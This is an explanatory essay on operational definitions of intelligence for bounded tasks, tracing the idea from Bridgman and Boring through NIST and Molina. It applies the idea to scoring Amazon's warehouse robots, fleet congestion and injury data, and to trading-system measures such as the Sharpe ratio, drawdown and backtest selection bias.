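# Operational definitions of intelligence for bounded tasks, and where they break down

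## What an operational definition of intelligence is, and what makes a task bounded

An operational definition defines a word by the procedure people use to measure what it refers to. For intelligence, that procedure is a test that produces a score. Engineers use such definitions all the time, often without writing them down. They call a warehouse robot, a trading system or a self-driving car intelligent to the degree that it does a specified job well, reliably, cheaply and safely. This approach avoids disputes about minds and lets a buyer compare two machines, but it requires someone to define the job beforehand.

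A task is bounded when people outside the system choose its goal, its performance measure (the number by which they judge success), its operating conditions (the places, inputs and circumstances in which the system is meant to work) and its limits on cost and harm, and keep all of these fixed while they judge the system. Sorting parcels in one depot at a target rate is a bounded task, but running a research programme usually is not, because researchers revise the question as they go. Many cases fall in between, and it helps to know who set the task, who set the measure, and what happened when either had to change.

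### Bridgman, Boring and the trouble with new procedures

The classic statement of the idea is *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) by Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who worked on very high pressures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, where every known gauge broke down, so he had to devise new measures. He concluded that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. The length of a table is what one gets by laying a ruler along it. No ruler can reach the moon, so physicists time a light signal there and back. Bridgman considered this a second operation and therefore, strictly, a second concept. He let the two concepts share a name as long as they gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever physicists could use both operations.

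The standard objection is that if each procedure defines its own concept, every improved instrument defines a new one. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1966 that science would then end up with endless separate concepts of length and temperature and no unified account of anything, and that scientists need the freedom to modify their measuring criteria as their theories grow. Donald Gillies made the related point that if the procedure is the whole meaning, it is valid by definition, so nobody can sensibly ask whether it is valid. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his equation of meanings with operations went too far when people took it out of context. The psychologists who kept operational definitions after that mostly used them provisionally, to state which observable results they would count as signs of what they wanted to study.

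In 1923, four years before Bridgman's book, the psychologist Edwin Boring gave an operational definition of intelligence. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, he wrote that "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this a narrow definition and a point of departure, to hold until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. His method for extending it was correlation. An intelligence test is a battery of smaller tests, such as arithmetic or verbal relations, and each measures some special ability together with a factor common to them all. Boring used the word intelligence only for the common factor and held that no single test could isolate it. He also mentioned army surgeons who had scored low on the tests but had the knowledge and skill the army needed. He thought they had acquired them relatively late.

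Engineers adopted Boring's sentence but dropped his common factor. In his terms, a robot's score for moving parcels measures a special ability mixed with an unknown amount of intelligence. Boring refused to count an animal's success in a maze as a test of intelligence until it was shown to correlate with the other tests, and by the same standard he would have had to reject the parcel score. An engineer can fairly answer that the common factor doesn't matter for this purpose, since a patient wants a surgeon who operates well, whatever the surgeon's test score. But the word "intelligent" then means much less than it did for Boring.

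### How AI took the idea over

In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991), James Albus, a robotics engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defined intelligence as "the ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment". An action is appropriate if it raises the probability of success, and success means reaching subgoals that serve the system's ultimate goal. Albus wanted the definition to cover everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build, as well as animals such as bees and squirrels. For engineers, its most useful part is his remark that both the ultimate goal and the criteria of success come from outside the system. Natural selection supplies them for animals, and designers, programmers and operators supply them for machines.

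This is only half an operational definition, because it specifies what would count as intelligence but gives no procedure for measuring it. Albus also described degrees of intelligence in terms of a machine's internal features, namely its computing power, the sophistication of its algorithms, and the information and values in its memory. On that account, two machines with identical records at the same task could differ in intelligence, which a strict operationalist would have to deny.

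NIST tried to supply the missing procedure. In 2000 it started a series of workshops to define measures and methods for evaluating intelligent systems in industry, homeland security and defence, according to NIST's *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS)* (2010). The white paper for the first workshop, NIST's *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, adopted Albus's definition and distinguished two things to measure. The first was a "vector of performance", made up of the outputs that the specification calls for, which testers compare with a target zone. The second was a "vector of intelligence", a profile of the machine's faculties, with a trial list of 25 entries such as how far ahead the machine plans and how many objects it can store. The organisers admitted to being "still in limbo" over which to measure. One contributor, L. Fogel, doubted that any absolute metric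 was possible, because the same accomplishment may be worth a great deal to one person and little to another. He also wanted the worth of a performance to include its cost, in some cases from research and testing through to daily operation.

By the next year the performance side had more or less won. In NIST's *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems* (2001), Messina, Meystel and Reeker required testers to define the job and the expected performance at the outset. They had no interest in a new Turing test, the kind of test in which a machine tries to pass for a human being, or in any examination of general knowledge. They did expect an intelligent system to cope with a wider range of operating conditions than an ordinary one, and to improve with experience. (Albus had not asked for learning. In his view a system can act intelligently without it, and learning only makes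 the system more so.)

Albus outlined such a test in a lecture printed in NIST's *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems* (2002). Soldiers drive a scout vehicle through a mission, and examiners score them on mission success, timeliness, resources spent, risk and probable casualties. A robot vehicle then attempts the same mission under the same scoring. A third vehicle retraces both routes and records slope, roughness, soil and ground cover, so that the examiners know how difficult the terrain was and can work out where the robot is fit for use. The plan covered night, rain, smoke and mud, but excluded oncoming traffic, pedestrians and traffic signals. The task is almost purely bounded, and none of the scores is labelled intelligence. Albus acknowledged in the same lecture that metrics for intelligent systems were still "vaguely defined and controversial".

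### Molina's scheme

*What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026, current version August 2026), a paper for students and practising engineers, gives a tidier version. It starts from an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. A user gives the agent a task T from a task class C, a set of similar jobs to which one performance measure P applies. An agent acts rationally when it selects the actions that maximise P, given the information it has and its capacity to process that information. For a self-driving car, C is passenger transport and P could be negative travel time, so that shorter trips score higher. For a system that recommends investments, P could be profit. Molina treats P as an external criterion that people choose when they specify the system and may build out of several factors.

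The best possible value, P_max, is often out of reach, because the agent has incomplete information and limited computing power. Engineers therefore aim for a sufficient threshold, P_suf, and accept a system when

P ≥ P_suf, where P_suf may lie below P_max.

Molina connects this with "bounded rationality", a term from Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. "Bounded" in that term refers to limits on the agent, while in "bounded task" it refers to limits people have placed on the job, so a very capable agent can have a tightly bounded task.

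If two financial analysts earn profits P₁ and P₂ for their clients, and P₁ > P₂, an observer can call the first more intelligent with respect to rational action without knowing how either of them thinks. Learning can be defined in the same terms, as the improvement ΔP = P′ − P that experience brings. One can also measure how long a system takes to reach P_suf.

All this holds only within one class. A car's minutes and an analyst's euros have no common scale, so Molina declines to use P as a general test of intelligence. Averaging many tasks into a single index would require choosing the tasks and their weights, and he sees no consensus on how to do that. Other researchers have tried to go beyond a single class. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score an agent across all computable environments, and François Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Molina also offers no rule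 for sorting systems into intelligent and unintelligent ones; he describes rational action as one of four properties, along with learning, autonomy and the ability to explain results.

This scheme gives each task class its own scale of intelligence, with nothing to connect the scales, a problem Hempel would have recognised. This matters little to an engineer who runs one depot. It matters more to anyone who wants to infer from a warehouse robot's good performance that its control software would also do well in a hospital.

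### The full form of the definition

P ≥ P_suf is a thin condition. It does not state where the performance has to hold, what it may cost or whom it may hurt. Molina deals with the first of these under autonomy, where he asks in how diverse a range of situations a system still reaches P_suf, and he allows safety and fuel consumption to enter P as factors. It is clearer to keep them apart. Neither Albus nor Molina writes the following as one formula, though most of its parts come from them or from the NIST papers. Let D be the set of operating conditions. A system achieves a task robustly, efficiently and safely if, for every condition d in D:

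- expected performance in d ≥ P_suf
- expected cost in d ≤ the budget
- probability of harm in d < the limit

Robustness comes from applying "for every condition d" to the first line. A system that fails in the rain can't make up for it by excelling in the sun, as it could if the formula averaged over all conditions. NIST's 2001 definition of robustness is similar, requiring correct functioning under invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Rong Gao and Lefteri Tsoukalas of Purdue University went further in the 2002 proceedings, writing that engineers tend to call a machine intelligent if it handles exceptions properly. By that standard, intelligence depends almost entirely on this one clause.

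However, the clause is only as demanding as the list D. A carmaker can satisfy it by shrinking D to dry roads in daylight. For vehicles, engineers call D the operational design domain, and a score means little without it. The conditions that matter most may also be rare, and testers may see too few instances of them to estimate performance.

Efficiency is the second line. The budget can be in money, time, energy, data or number of actions, and it gives Fogel's demand about cost a definite place. (The 2001 white paper uses "efficiency" more loosely, for how well a system does things right.)

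Safety is the third line, and it is kept separate from the performance measure so that high throughput can't offset injuries. If designers instead subtracted 1,000 items from a robot's score for every injury, a fast enough robot could hurt somebody each week and still get a high score. Someone still has to set the safety limit, which is rarely zero, and no measurement can settle how much risk to other people is acceptable.

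### Two robots and three verdicts

A test's result can depend heavily on choices that people make before the test begins. Suppose two robots move items in a warehouse. Robot A handles 300 items an hour when the packaging is familiar and 180 when it is new, while Robot B handles 260 and 250.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar packaging (items an hour) | 300 | 260 |
| New packaging (items an hour) | 180 | 250 |
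| Average, 90% of hours on familiar and 10% on new | 288 | 259 |
| Average, half of hours on familiar and half on new | 240 | 255 |
| At least 240 in both conditions? | No | Yes |

In a warehouse where a robot spends 90% of its working hours on familiar packaging, A averages 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 180 = 288 items an hour and B averages 259, so A is the more intelligent robot by Molina's comparison. If the hours are split evenly between familiar and new packaging, A averages 240 and B averages 255, so B is the more intelligent. The two are equal when new packaging takes up about 36% of the working hours. The ranking changes with the warehouse's mix of packaging, even though the robots stay the same.

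A manager could instead set a floor of 240 in both conditions, in which case B passes and A fails whatever the mix. A's average at the even mix is exactly 240, so a manager who applied the same number to the average would accept A, even though it manages only 180 when the packaging is new. The average is a sensible guide if slow hours merely delay a few parcels, but the floor is better if a slow hour means that a lorry leaves half empty.

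None of this accounts for cost. If B cost more to run than the budget allows, neither robot would satisfy the full definition, and the manager would have to give up the floor, the budget or the plan to use a robot.

### Problems that nobody has finished specifying

The manager in the example knew what she wanted. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, examined what happens when people don't. For Simon, a well-structured problem has a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal, the states in between and the permitted moves. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation must match the laws of nature accurately. All of this must take only a practicable amount of computation. Simon called all other problems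 ill structured. His example was an architect designing a house. The client cannot state in full what would make the house good, and many of the requirements become clear only during the design process.

Simon did not think there was a sharp line between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even chess is well structured at most while a player considers a single move, because over a whole game the player keeps redefining the problem. He came close to denying that the world contains any well-structured problems. People produce them by formalising ill-structured ones until a solver can work on them, as the architect does when she breaks the house down into a roof, a heating system and so on.

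People have to set the limits of a bounded task. Part of what an outsider admires in a good warehouse robot is the work of the people who decided what counted as an item, which packages to exclude and how many an hour would be enough. A bounded task can still be ill-structured. City driving, for example, can have a fixed measure and fixed limits, but it remains ill-structured for the car because no one can give it an accurate model of what every other driver will do.

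The distinction also eases a tension in the NIST papers. The 2000 white paper from NIST contrasts closed systems, for which users can list every requirement in measurable variables, with open ones, in which variables and rules emerge only during operation. It argues that closed systems need only a simple controller and that intelligence would be excessive. Its example is an imagined climate-control device that starts adjusting the humidity and looking for correlations in the operator's commands when the operator only wanted a steady temperature. Yet NIST's work a year later insisted on defining the job at the outset. Both positions make sense if the measure is closed and the surroundings are open, because testers need a fixed measure, while a machine needs intelligence only where its designers could not list in advance what it would meet.

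What counts as "outside the system" depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, and Molina points out that the developer decides this. He describes a junction where one program switches the traffic lights within set time margins, while a second program watches the queues and resets those margins when the lights perform badly. The limits come from outside the first program. If an engineer treats the two programs as one system, the same limits come from inside it, and only the aim of keeping traffic moving still comes from people. The claim that a machine sets its own tasks can therefore be true for one choice of boundary and false for another.

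Even a well-chosen measure can become unreliable with use. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually quoted in a broader wording from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In the warehouse, items per hour is a fair sign of useful work as long as nobody is trying hard to raise it. Once a supplier's contract depends on it, engineers will tune the robot to take the light packages first, or to put things down harder than a person would, and the number will rise without customers becoming more satisfied. The manager can add damaged goods to the measure, and probably should, but this year's scores will then come from a different procedure than last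 year's, and Bridgman would have said that the two no longer measure the same thing.

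## How warehouse robots are scored

Amazon keeps much of its stock in fabric pods, four-sided shelving units that mobile robots carry around the warehouse. Workers put items into the pods' bins by hand more than 14 billion times a year, which Amazon calls stowing. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that the company built to do some of this work. Amazon wanted the robot to stow 80% of the items in a warehouse at 300 an hour, for more than 20 hours a day, seven days a week. It also had to pack the bins as densely as people do and avoid dropping or damaging items. The task is bounded because Amazon chose the goal, the measure and the limits.

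### From the tote to the bin

A worker first takes each item out of a plastic tote, checks it for damage and holds back anything the robot can't take, such as liquids. One worker feeds three robotic stations, each with 32 slots where items wait until the software finds a place for them.

When a pod arrives, cameras photograph it and the software estimates how much room each bin has. Elastic bands across the front of the bins partly hide the contents, so the engineers trained the vision models to account for them. The software then picks an item, a bin and a movement that suit one another. One machine pulls the bands aside while the main arm collects the item. The robot's tool, which Amazon compares to "a ruler stuck onto a hair straightener", combines a thin metal plank with a gripper. If the bin has a gap, the gripper feeds the item straight in. Otherwise, the robot first slides the plank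 into the bin and pushes the contents to one side.

The robot checks the result mostly by touch. The plank's position and the force on it show how wide a gap it has made. If the gap is too narrow, the robot returns the item to the slots for another attempt. Otherwise, small conveyor belts in the gripper push the item into the bin, and the gripper's width as it closes shows whether the item has left it. New camera images then update the estimate of the remaining space.

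### Counting successes and failures

By the time of the paper, the system had made more than 500,000 stows. Human observers labelled the outcomes of the latest 100,000 attempts. The robot stowed the item correctly in 85.86% of them and failed but kept the item safely in 9.31%. It dropped something on the floor in 3.77%, damaged something in 0.24%, and left another fault, such as an item sticking out of the bin, in 0.82%. Results were much worse when the robot had to make room first. The table gives the share of attempts, with the average time per attempt in brackets.

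| Outcome | Straight into a gap | After sweeping the contents aside |
|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 90.7% (10.9 s) | 66.7% (13.7 s) |
| Failed, item kept | 5.7% (18.2 s) | 23.7% (19.7 s) |
| Dropped, damaged or other fault | 3.6% (10.2 s) | 9.7% (16.8 s) |

An hourly rate is a poor measure by itself because dropping a book can take the robot less time than saving it. When the robot is filling an existing gap, an attempt that ends in a fault takes about 10 seconds, while one in which it keeps the item and puts it back takes about 18.

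The formula that Hudson and colleagues give for planning has the same weakness. Suppose the robot has stowed N items in time T, and a possible next attempt has probability p of success, taking t₁ seconds if it succeeds and t₀ if it fails. The expected rate after that attempt is

p × (N + 1)/(T + t₁) + (1 − p) × N/(T + t₀).

A planner that maximises this number sensibly takes more risk when the rate is low, but the formula treats every kind of failure alike. In a trial at one station, a planner that used the formula with learned estimates of p and of the times averaged 326 items an hour, compared with 308 for a simpler planner that ranked movements by their past success.

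In 4.8% of all stows the robot failed to clear the elastic bands completely. It tried to insert the item anyway, because this takes only one to four seconds more and still works 60% of the time. These cases caused 19% of the drops. Hudson and colleagues write that this behaviour has to change and that expansion will need "a disproportionate focus on reducing defects". As Goodhart's law would suggest, pursuing the rate caused problems that the rate didn't measure, and the engineers themselves had to change what the measure emphasised.

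Other Amazon engineers took a similar view of a picking arm. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) points out that a failed pick does little harm if the item stays undamaged in its tote. A dropped item may block a neighbouring machine, and two items picked at once cause errors further down the line. In a week-long test of about 17,000 picks, the paper's new method showed the potential to cut wrong picks by 38% and drops by 41%, but double picks by only 2%, a difference that a single success rate would not show.

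### Comparing the robot with people

In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, and people working on the same floor stowed 243. The robots reached 92% of the human rate but only 75% of the 300 an hour in the specification. Whether they were good enough depends on which of these numbers Amazon uses as the threshold.

The gap between robots and people has narrowed a good deal in a decade. According to *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016), the best entry in that year's contest handled about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person. The comparison over time is rough because the contest used different tasks and far fewer kinds of item.

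The stowing robot looks more efficient when judged by the labour it needs than by its hourly rate. One worker feeds three stations, which together stow 672 items an hour at the average rate. However, at the measured drop rate, each station also drops about ten items an hour, and somebody has to deal with them. A full measure of efficiency would include that person's time, repairs and the price of the machines.

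Success rates also depend on which requests are counted. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, describes a sister system to Amazon's stowing robot, also called Vulcan, that takes items out of pods. Between January and March 2025 it attempted 5,157 extractions and completed 4,690, a success rate of 90.9%, which is the figure an engineer needs when improving the arm. But the warehouse had assigned it 6,561 requests. BTW Media calculates that it completed only 71.5% of these, mainly because the software often found no safe way to pick the item and passed the job to a person. A manager deciding how many people to employ needs this lower figure.

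Amazon's *Visual Foresight for Robotic Stow* (2026) measures how well a model predicts what a bin will look like after an item goes in. For items that fit straight into a gap, the predicted outline of the new item overlapped the real one by about 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for the better of two simple rules. Such predictions could help a planner choose between bins, but the test used only successful stows, and the paper gives no new success rate or hourly rate for the robot. Deployment has meanwhile slowed. Hogg (2025) reported plans for wider use in the United States and Germany in 2026, whereas Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) puts the expansion in 2027.

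### When many robots share a floor

A robot can follow its own route perfectly and still slow the others down. Suppose ten robots carry pods between storage and a workstation. A trip through a narrow aisle takes 25 seconds, but the aisle admits only one robot every five seconds, so five robots fill it. If more than five use it, they queue, and each trip takes 5n seconds, where n is the number of robots using the aisle. A trip by the outer route always takes 50 seconds.

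| Robots using the aisle | Aisle trip | Outer trip | Fleet total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 s | 50 s | 1,080 trips |
| 6 | 30 s | 50 s | 1,008 trips |
| 9 | 45 s | 50 s | 792 trips |

Scoring each robot on its own trip time would reward moves that reduce the fleet's output. With five robots on each route, a robot on the outer route can cut its trip from 50 seconds to 30 by switching to the aisle. The fleet then completes 72 fewer trips an hour, because the aisle was already at capacity and the outer route now has one fewer robot. If every robot keeps choosing the faster route for itself, nine end up in the aisle and the fleet's output falls by more than a quarter.

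Amazon's *DeepFleet* (2025), a set of models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots, uses a measure that captures this loss. The congestion delay is

(t_total − t_free)/t_total,

where t_total is the actual travel time and t_free is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through one another. For the nine robots in the crowded aisle it is (45 − 25)/45, or 44%.

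Amazon's DeepFleet models predict where warehouse robots will go over the next 60 seconds. Amazon scored four designs' forecasts against seven days of records from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of training. The best design's forecast of the share of time lost to congestion was off by 3.4%, and the worst design's by 187%. Amazon also says that DeepFleet cut the fleet's travel time by 10%, as Infobae reports, but BTW Media notes that the paper contains no before-and-after comparison to support the claim. Better forecasts could well shorten travel times, but only if the routing software uses them well.

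Researchers outside the company can compare methods in the League of Robot Runners, a programming competition on simulated floors. *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (2024) defines the competition's throughput as the average number of goals the robots collectively reach per time step. For each test floor, the organisers divide an entry's throughput by the best throughput submitted. A program that reaches 9 goals per step when the best reaches 10 scores 0.9. If a rival later reaches 12, the same program's score falls to 0.75, because the score ranks entrants against each other rather than measuring them against a fixed standard.

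The competition has also expanded the task. In the version this paper describes, separate software gave each robot its next goal and the entry only planned the paths. In the 2024 competition instances, one program has to assign the jobs as well. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) used an AI coding agent to write such programs. It asked for maximum throughput without collisions or invalid assignments, with one second of computing per step and 32 gigabytes of memory. These conditions closely match the performance, cost and harm lines of the full definition, except that simulated collisions cause no injuries.

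### Speed and distance limits

International standards set minimum safety requirements for real machines. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks. Companies can keep people out with fences whose gates stop the machines when opened. They can also let people and machines share a space if the machines detect people and slow or stop in time. ISO 10218 also permits robot arms working close to people to touch them, within limits on force and pressure.

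Where a robot has to stop before anyone touches it, the distance it must keep is roughly

(person's speed × time until the robot stands still) + distance the robot covers in that time + a margin for sensor error.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards a robot that drives at 2 metres a second and needs half a second and 0.6 metres to stop. The person covers 0.8 metres while the robot stops, so with a margin of 0.2 metres, the required distance is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6 metres. At half the speed, the robot stops in 0.3 seconds and 0.2 metres, and the distance falls to about 0.9 metres. A slower robot can therefore work closer to people, but it moves fewer items per hour.

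The limit takes another form on Amazon's fenced floors. Fortune (2019) described a worker who wears a belt when entering to pick up fallen goods. The belt stops the nearest robots and makes others slow down or change route. In the ten-robot example, closing the aisle for five minutes reduces throughput by 60 trips if its five robots wait, or by 30 if the software sends them round the outside. The fleet's score therefore depends on both the constraint and how well the software reroutes the robots. If managers reward throughput alone, floor staff have a reason to hurry or to close too small an area.

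These standards mainly cover what a machine may do to a person's body and include little about how fast people have to work to keep up with it.

### Injuries at robotic warehouses

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran looked for the effects of that pace in annual injury records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020. They compared robotic sites with conventional ones and separated severe injuries, which make a worker miss days of work, from the rest. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) gives broken bones and traumatic falls as examples of severe injuries, and strains and repetitive-motion problems as examples of non-severe ones. Robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots*, which describes the sample as more than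 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019.

The researchers found evidence that faster work explains part of the increase. In online comments, some workers at robotic sites said the labour was lighter but their picking targets were two or three times as high as elsewhere. Nobody has independently verified these comments. The study also can't prove that the robots caused the difference, because Amazon didn't assign them to warehouses at random.

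If the percentages are taken at face value, a site with four severe and four non-severe injuries per 100 workers would go to 2.4 severe and about 7.1 non-severe. Total injuries would rise from 8 to 9.5 even though severe injuries fell. The total rises whenever non-severe injuries make up more than about a third of the original number. The same site could then fail a safety limit on all injuries but pass one on severe injuries.

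Earlier counts, by contrast, showed higher rates of serious injury at robotic sites. OnLabor cites a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54% above the rate at its other sites. Engadget reports that the news organisation Reveal found a 50% higher rate at robotic warehouses for 2016 to 2019. Part of the disagreement is probably due to different definitions of "serious". Campaigners often include injuries that lead to either time off or lighter duties, whereas the academic study counts an injury as severe only when the worker misses days. Simple averages also don't account for other differences between the sites, such as size and order volume.

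In December 2024, after an 18-month investigation, the US Senate's health and labour committee, under Bernie Sanders, concluded that Amazon's warehouses had 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, as Infobae reports. It also found that over seven years Amazon's workers had been almost twice as likely to get hurt as those in other warehouses, and blamed the pressure on them to move faster. Amazon replied that the investigation "wasn’t a fact-finding mission" and accused the committee of twisting information, according to Black Enterprise's *Amazon Warehouse Worker Fired While Recovering From On-The-Job Injuries, Lawsuit Says*. The company has also said that between 2019 and 2025 its global rate of recordable incidents improved by 43% and its rate of incidents with lost time by 70%. These figures can all be true, because the committee compared Amazon with other firms and Amazon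 compared itself with its own past, but neither comparison isolates the effect of robots.

### The arm, the fleet or the building

Neither an arm's score nor the mobile robots' throughput includes the strain on a picker at the next station. Workers' injuries count only if the test covers the whole building, including the people in it. Molina remarks that the developer decides where a system ends, and here that decision determines whether injuries count.

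Testing a robot alone can miss its effects on the rest of the warehouse. When the picking robot can't extract an item, the pod has to make an extra trip to a person, according to Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026). The arm's record shows one unfilled request, but the fleet carries more traffic and the building pays for a worker's time. The missed effect can also be a benefit. Hudson and colleagues estimate that using their robot only for the top rows would raise the human stowing rate by 4.5%, because people would no longer need step ladders.

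Amazon publishes some scores for whole buildings. Tye Brady, chief technologist at Amazon Robotics, says in Fast Company's *Amazon claims its robots aren't coming for your fulfillment-center job* that the warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, fulfils orders 25% faster than the company's other buildings. Fulfilment speed is closer to what a customer cares about than stows per hour. But Shreveport combines several robotic systems with new software and a new layout, and Amazon hasn't published a baseline that would let an outsider work out how much each contributed.

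The company can also reject a robot that performs well at its own job. In October 2025, Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a station with several coordinated arms, and said it could already handle about 75% of the types of item at its sites. A February 2026 update to Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025) states that Amazon no longer uses it. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* says Amazon dropped Blue Jay because it was expensive, hard to manufacture and a poor fit with the warehouse's workflow. Blue Jay may have met the performance condition, but it failed on cost to the building as a whole.

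Amazon builds the robots, buys them and employs the people who work beside them, so it makes most of these choices alone. Standards bodies set some of the limits on harm. The unions and the Senate committee were in effect asking for a wider boundary that includes the workers' pace as well as the machines' output.

### Items outside the operating conditions

Amazon's stowing robot depends on a worker to remove liquids and damaged goods first, and it sends back items that it can't turn or fit. These refusals are safe, but they leave more work for people. Amazon could raise the robot's success rate by having the worker hold back more items, but that would narrow the conditions it operates under. The specification guards against this by requiring the robot to accept 80% of the stock.

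The harder cases are items that look suitable but aren't. One was a soft toy in a plastic bag, which caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid to the floor. The toy was too soft for the force sensors to detect the problem. The gripper also squeezed every item with the same force, which crushed some lightweight boxes. Amazon adds new products continuously, so no list of approved items can be complete. A robot's robustness therefore depends heavily on whether it detects when an attempt is going wrong.

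Engineers hope that general-purpose robot models will cope better with unfamiliar items. These models turn camera images and usually a written instruction into movements, and developers can adapt one model to many jobs. So far engineers score them much like other robots. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a humanoid robot restocked a shelf with bags of crisps. It succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts, at 24.3 seconds a bag. After further training it succeeded in 21 of 50, at 22.4 seconds a bag, but the five extra successes could easily be chance. The longest run of bags without a manual reset fell from four to one, so the robot may have become less useful in a shop even as its success rate rose.

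*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) gave its robot one minute to move each bag from a bin into a box and sorted the failures by type, such as grasping several bags at once. The testers removed the bag after every attempt, even the failed ones. On a working line, a bag that the robot couldn't move would still be in the way, so a success rate from this test probably overstates how well the robot would perform there.

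General-purpose models widen the range of jobs a machine might attempt, but each job still needs its own measure and threshold. A bigger change would come if robots helped set the tasks. FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers* reports that the next version of Proteus, Amazon's cart-moving robot that works around people, accepts instructions in ordinary language and works out the priority, route and timing itself. Amazon is still testing it in laboratories and expects to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. Employees will still tell it what needs moving. But if the robot decides which cart goes first, a delivery may be late because it chose a bad order rather than because it drove slowly, and Amazon will need a way to score that choice too.

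## How trading systems are scored

Molina suggests scoring investment software by profit. The investor sets the goal, picks the measure and decides how large a loss is acceptable. Profit is harder to interpret than a count of stowed and dropped items, because a trading system can make money by trading well or because prices happened to move its way. When a robot puts a book in the right bin, the result is almost certainly not luck. Most of the difficulty in scoring trading systems comes from separating good trading from luck.

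### Return, Sharpe ratio and drawdown

The simplest measure is the return over a period:

return = (final value − starting value) / starting value.

A gambler who doubles her money on one spin of a roulette wheel has a return of 100%, so investors also want to know how much risk a system took. According to *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026), the most widely used statistic for comparing trading strategies is the Sharpe ratio, which bears the name of the economist William Sharpe:

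SR = mean of (r − r_f) / standard deviation of (r − r_f).

Here r is the return in one period, such as a day, and r_f is what a nearly riskless asset, such as a government bond, earned in the same period. Analysts multiply the ratio by √q, where q is the number of periods in a year, to compare strategies that trade at different frequencies. A system that beats government bonds by an average of 0.05% a day, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a daily ratio of 0.05. With 252 trading days a year, its annual ratio is about 0.8.

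The third common measure, maximum drawdown, is the worst fall from an earlier peak. At each moment one calculates

(highest value so far − current value) / highest value so far,

and the maximum drawdown is the largest of these numbers.

Suppose two systems each gain 5% in each of four months and lose 4% in each of two, and ignore interest. Both end the half-year up 12%, with an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.5. The first system's losing months are far apart, so its maximum drawdown is 4%, while the second's are consecutive, so its maximum drawdown is 7.8%. The difference will matter to an investor who has to withdraw her money at a bad moment. If the second system's owner borrows enough to double every gain and loss, the mean and standard deviation both double, so the Sharpe ratio stays at 1.5, but the maximum drawdown rises to 15.4%.

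The Sharpe ratio mainly measures how efficiently a system uses risk to earn returns. It covers trading costs only if the analyst subtracts them first. Drawdown is closer to a safety constraint, although it counts only the owner's losses, and only those that have already happened. These measures are weak on robustness because they summarise a single stretch of history, which may not include a crash and so may not show how the system performs in one. For example, a system that sells insurance against market crashes can earn a steady 1% a month for years, with a very high Sharpe ratio and hardly any drawdown, and then lose everything in a week when the market crashes.

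### How high luck can reach

A Sharpe ratio calculated from past returns is only an estimate of the true one. For independent, normally distributed returns, its standard error on an annual scale, as Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, explain, is approximately

√((1 + SR²/2q) / y),

where y is the number of years of data. With daily returns the SR² term hardly matters, and the error is about 1/√y. If investors test a worthless system on one year of data, its ratio will fall outside the range from −1 to +1 about a third of the time. Even a good system, with a true ratio of 1, needs about four years before its expected result is two standard errors above zero.

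That calculation applies to a single system chosen in advance. Developers usually try many versions on past prices, in a simulation called a backtest, and keep the best. If they test N worthless strategies on one year of independent returns, the measured ratios behave like N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that one draw stays below x is Φ(x), the normal distribution function, so the chance that all N do is Φ(x)ᴺ. Let a be the level that each draw has a one-in-N chance of exceeding, so that Φ(a) = 1 − 1/N. For 100 strategies, a is 2.33. The chance that none of them exceeds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the highest ratio has a 63% chance of exceeding it.

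To find the average of the best draw, Bailey and colleagues use a result from the statistics of extremes. As N grows, the highest draw follows a fixed pattern, the Gumbel distribution, which starts from a and has a scale b. The scale is the distance from a up to the level that each draw exceeds with probability 1/(N × 2.718). The mean of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577 scale units above its starting level, so

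expected best ≈ a + 0.577 × b.

For 100 strategies this is 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35 = 2.53. Testing on more years of data divides the result by √y.

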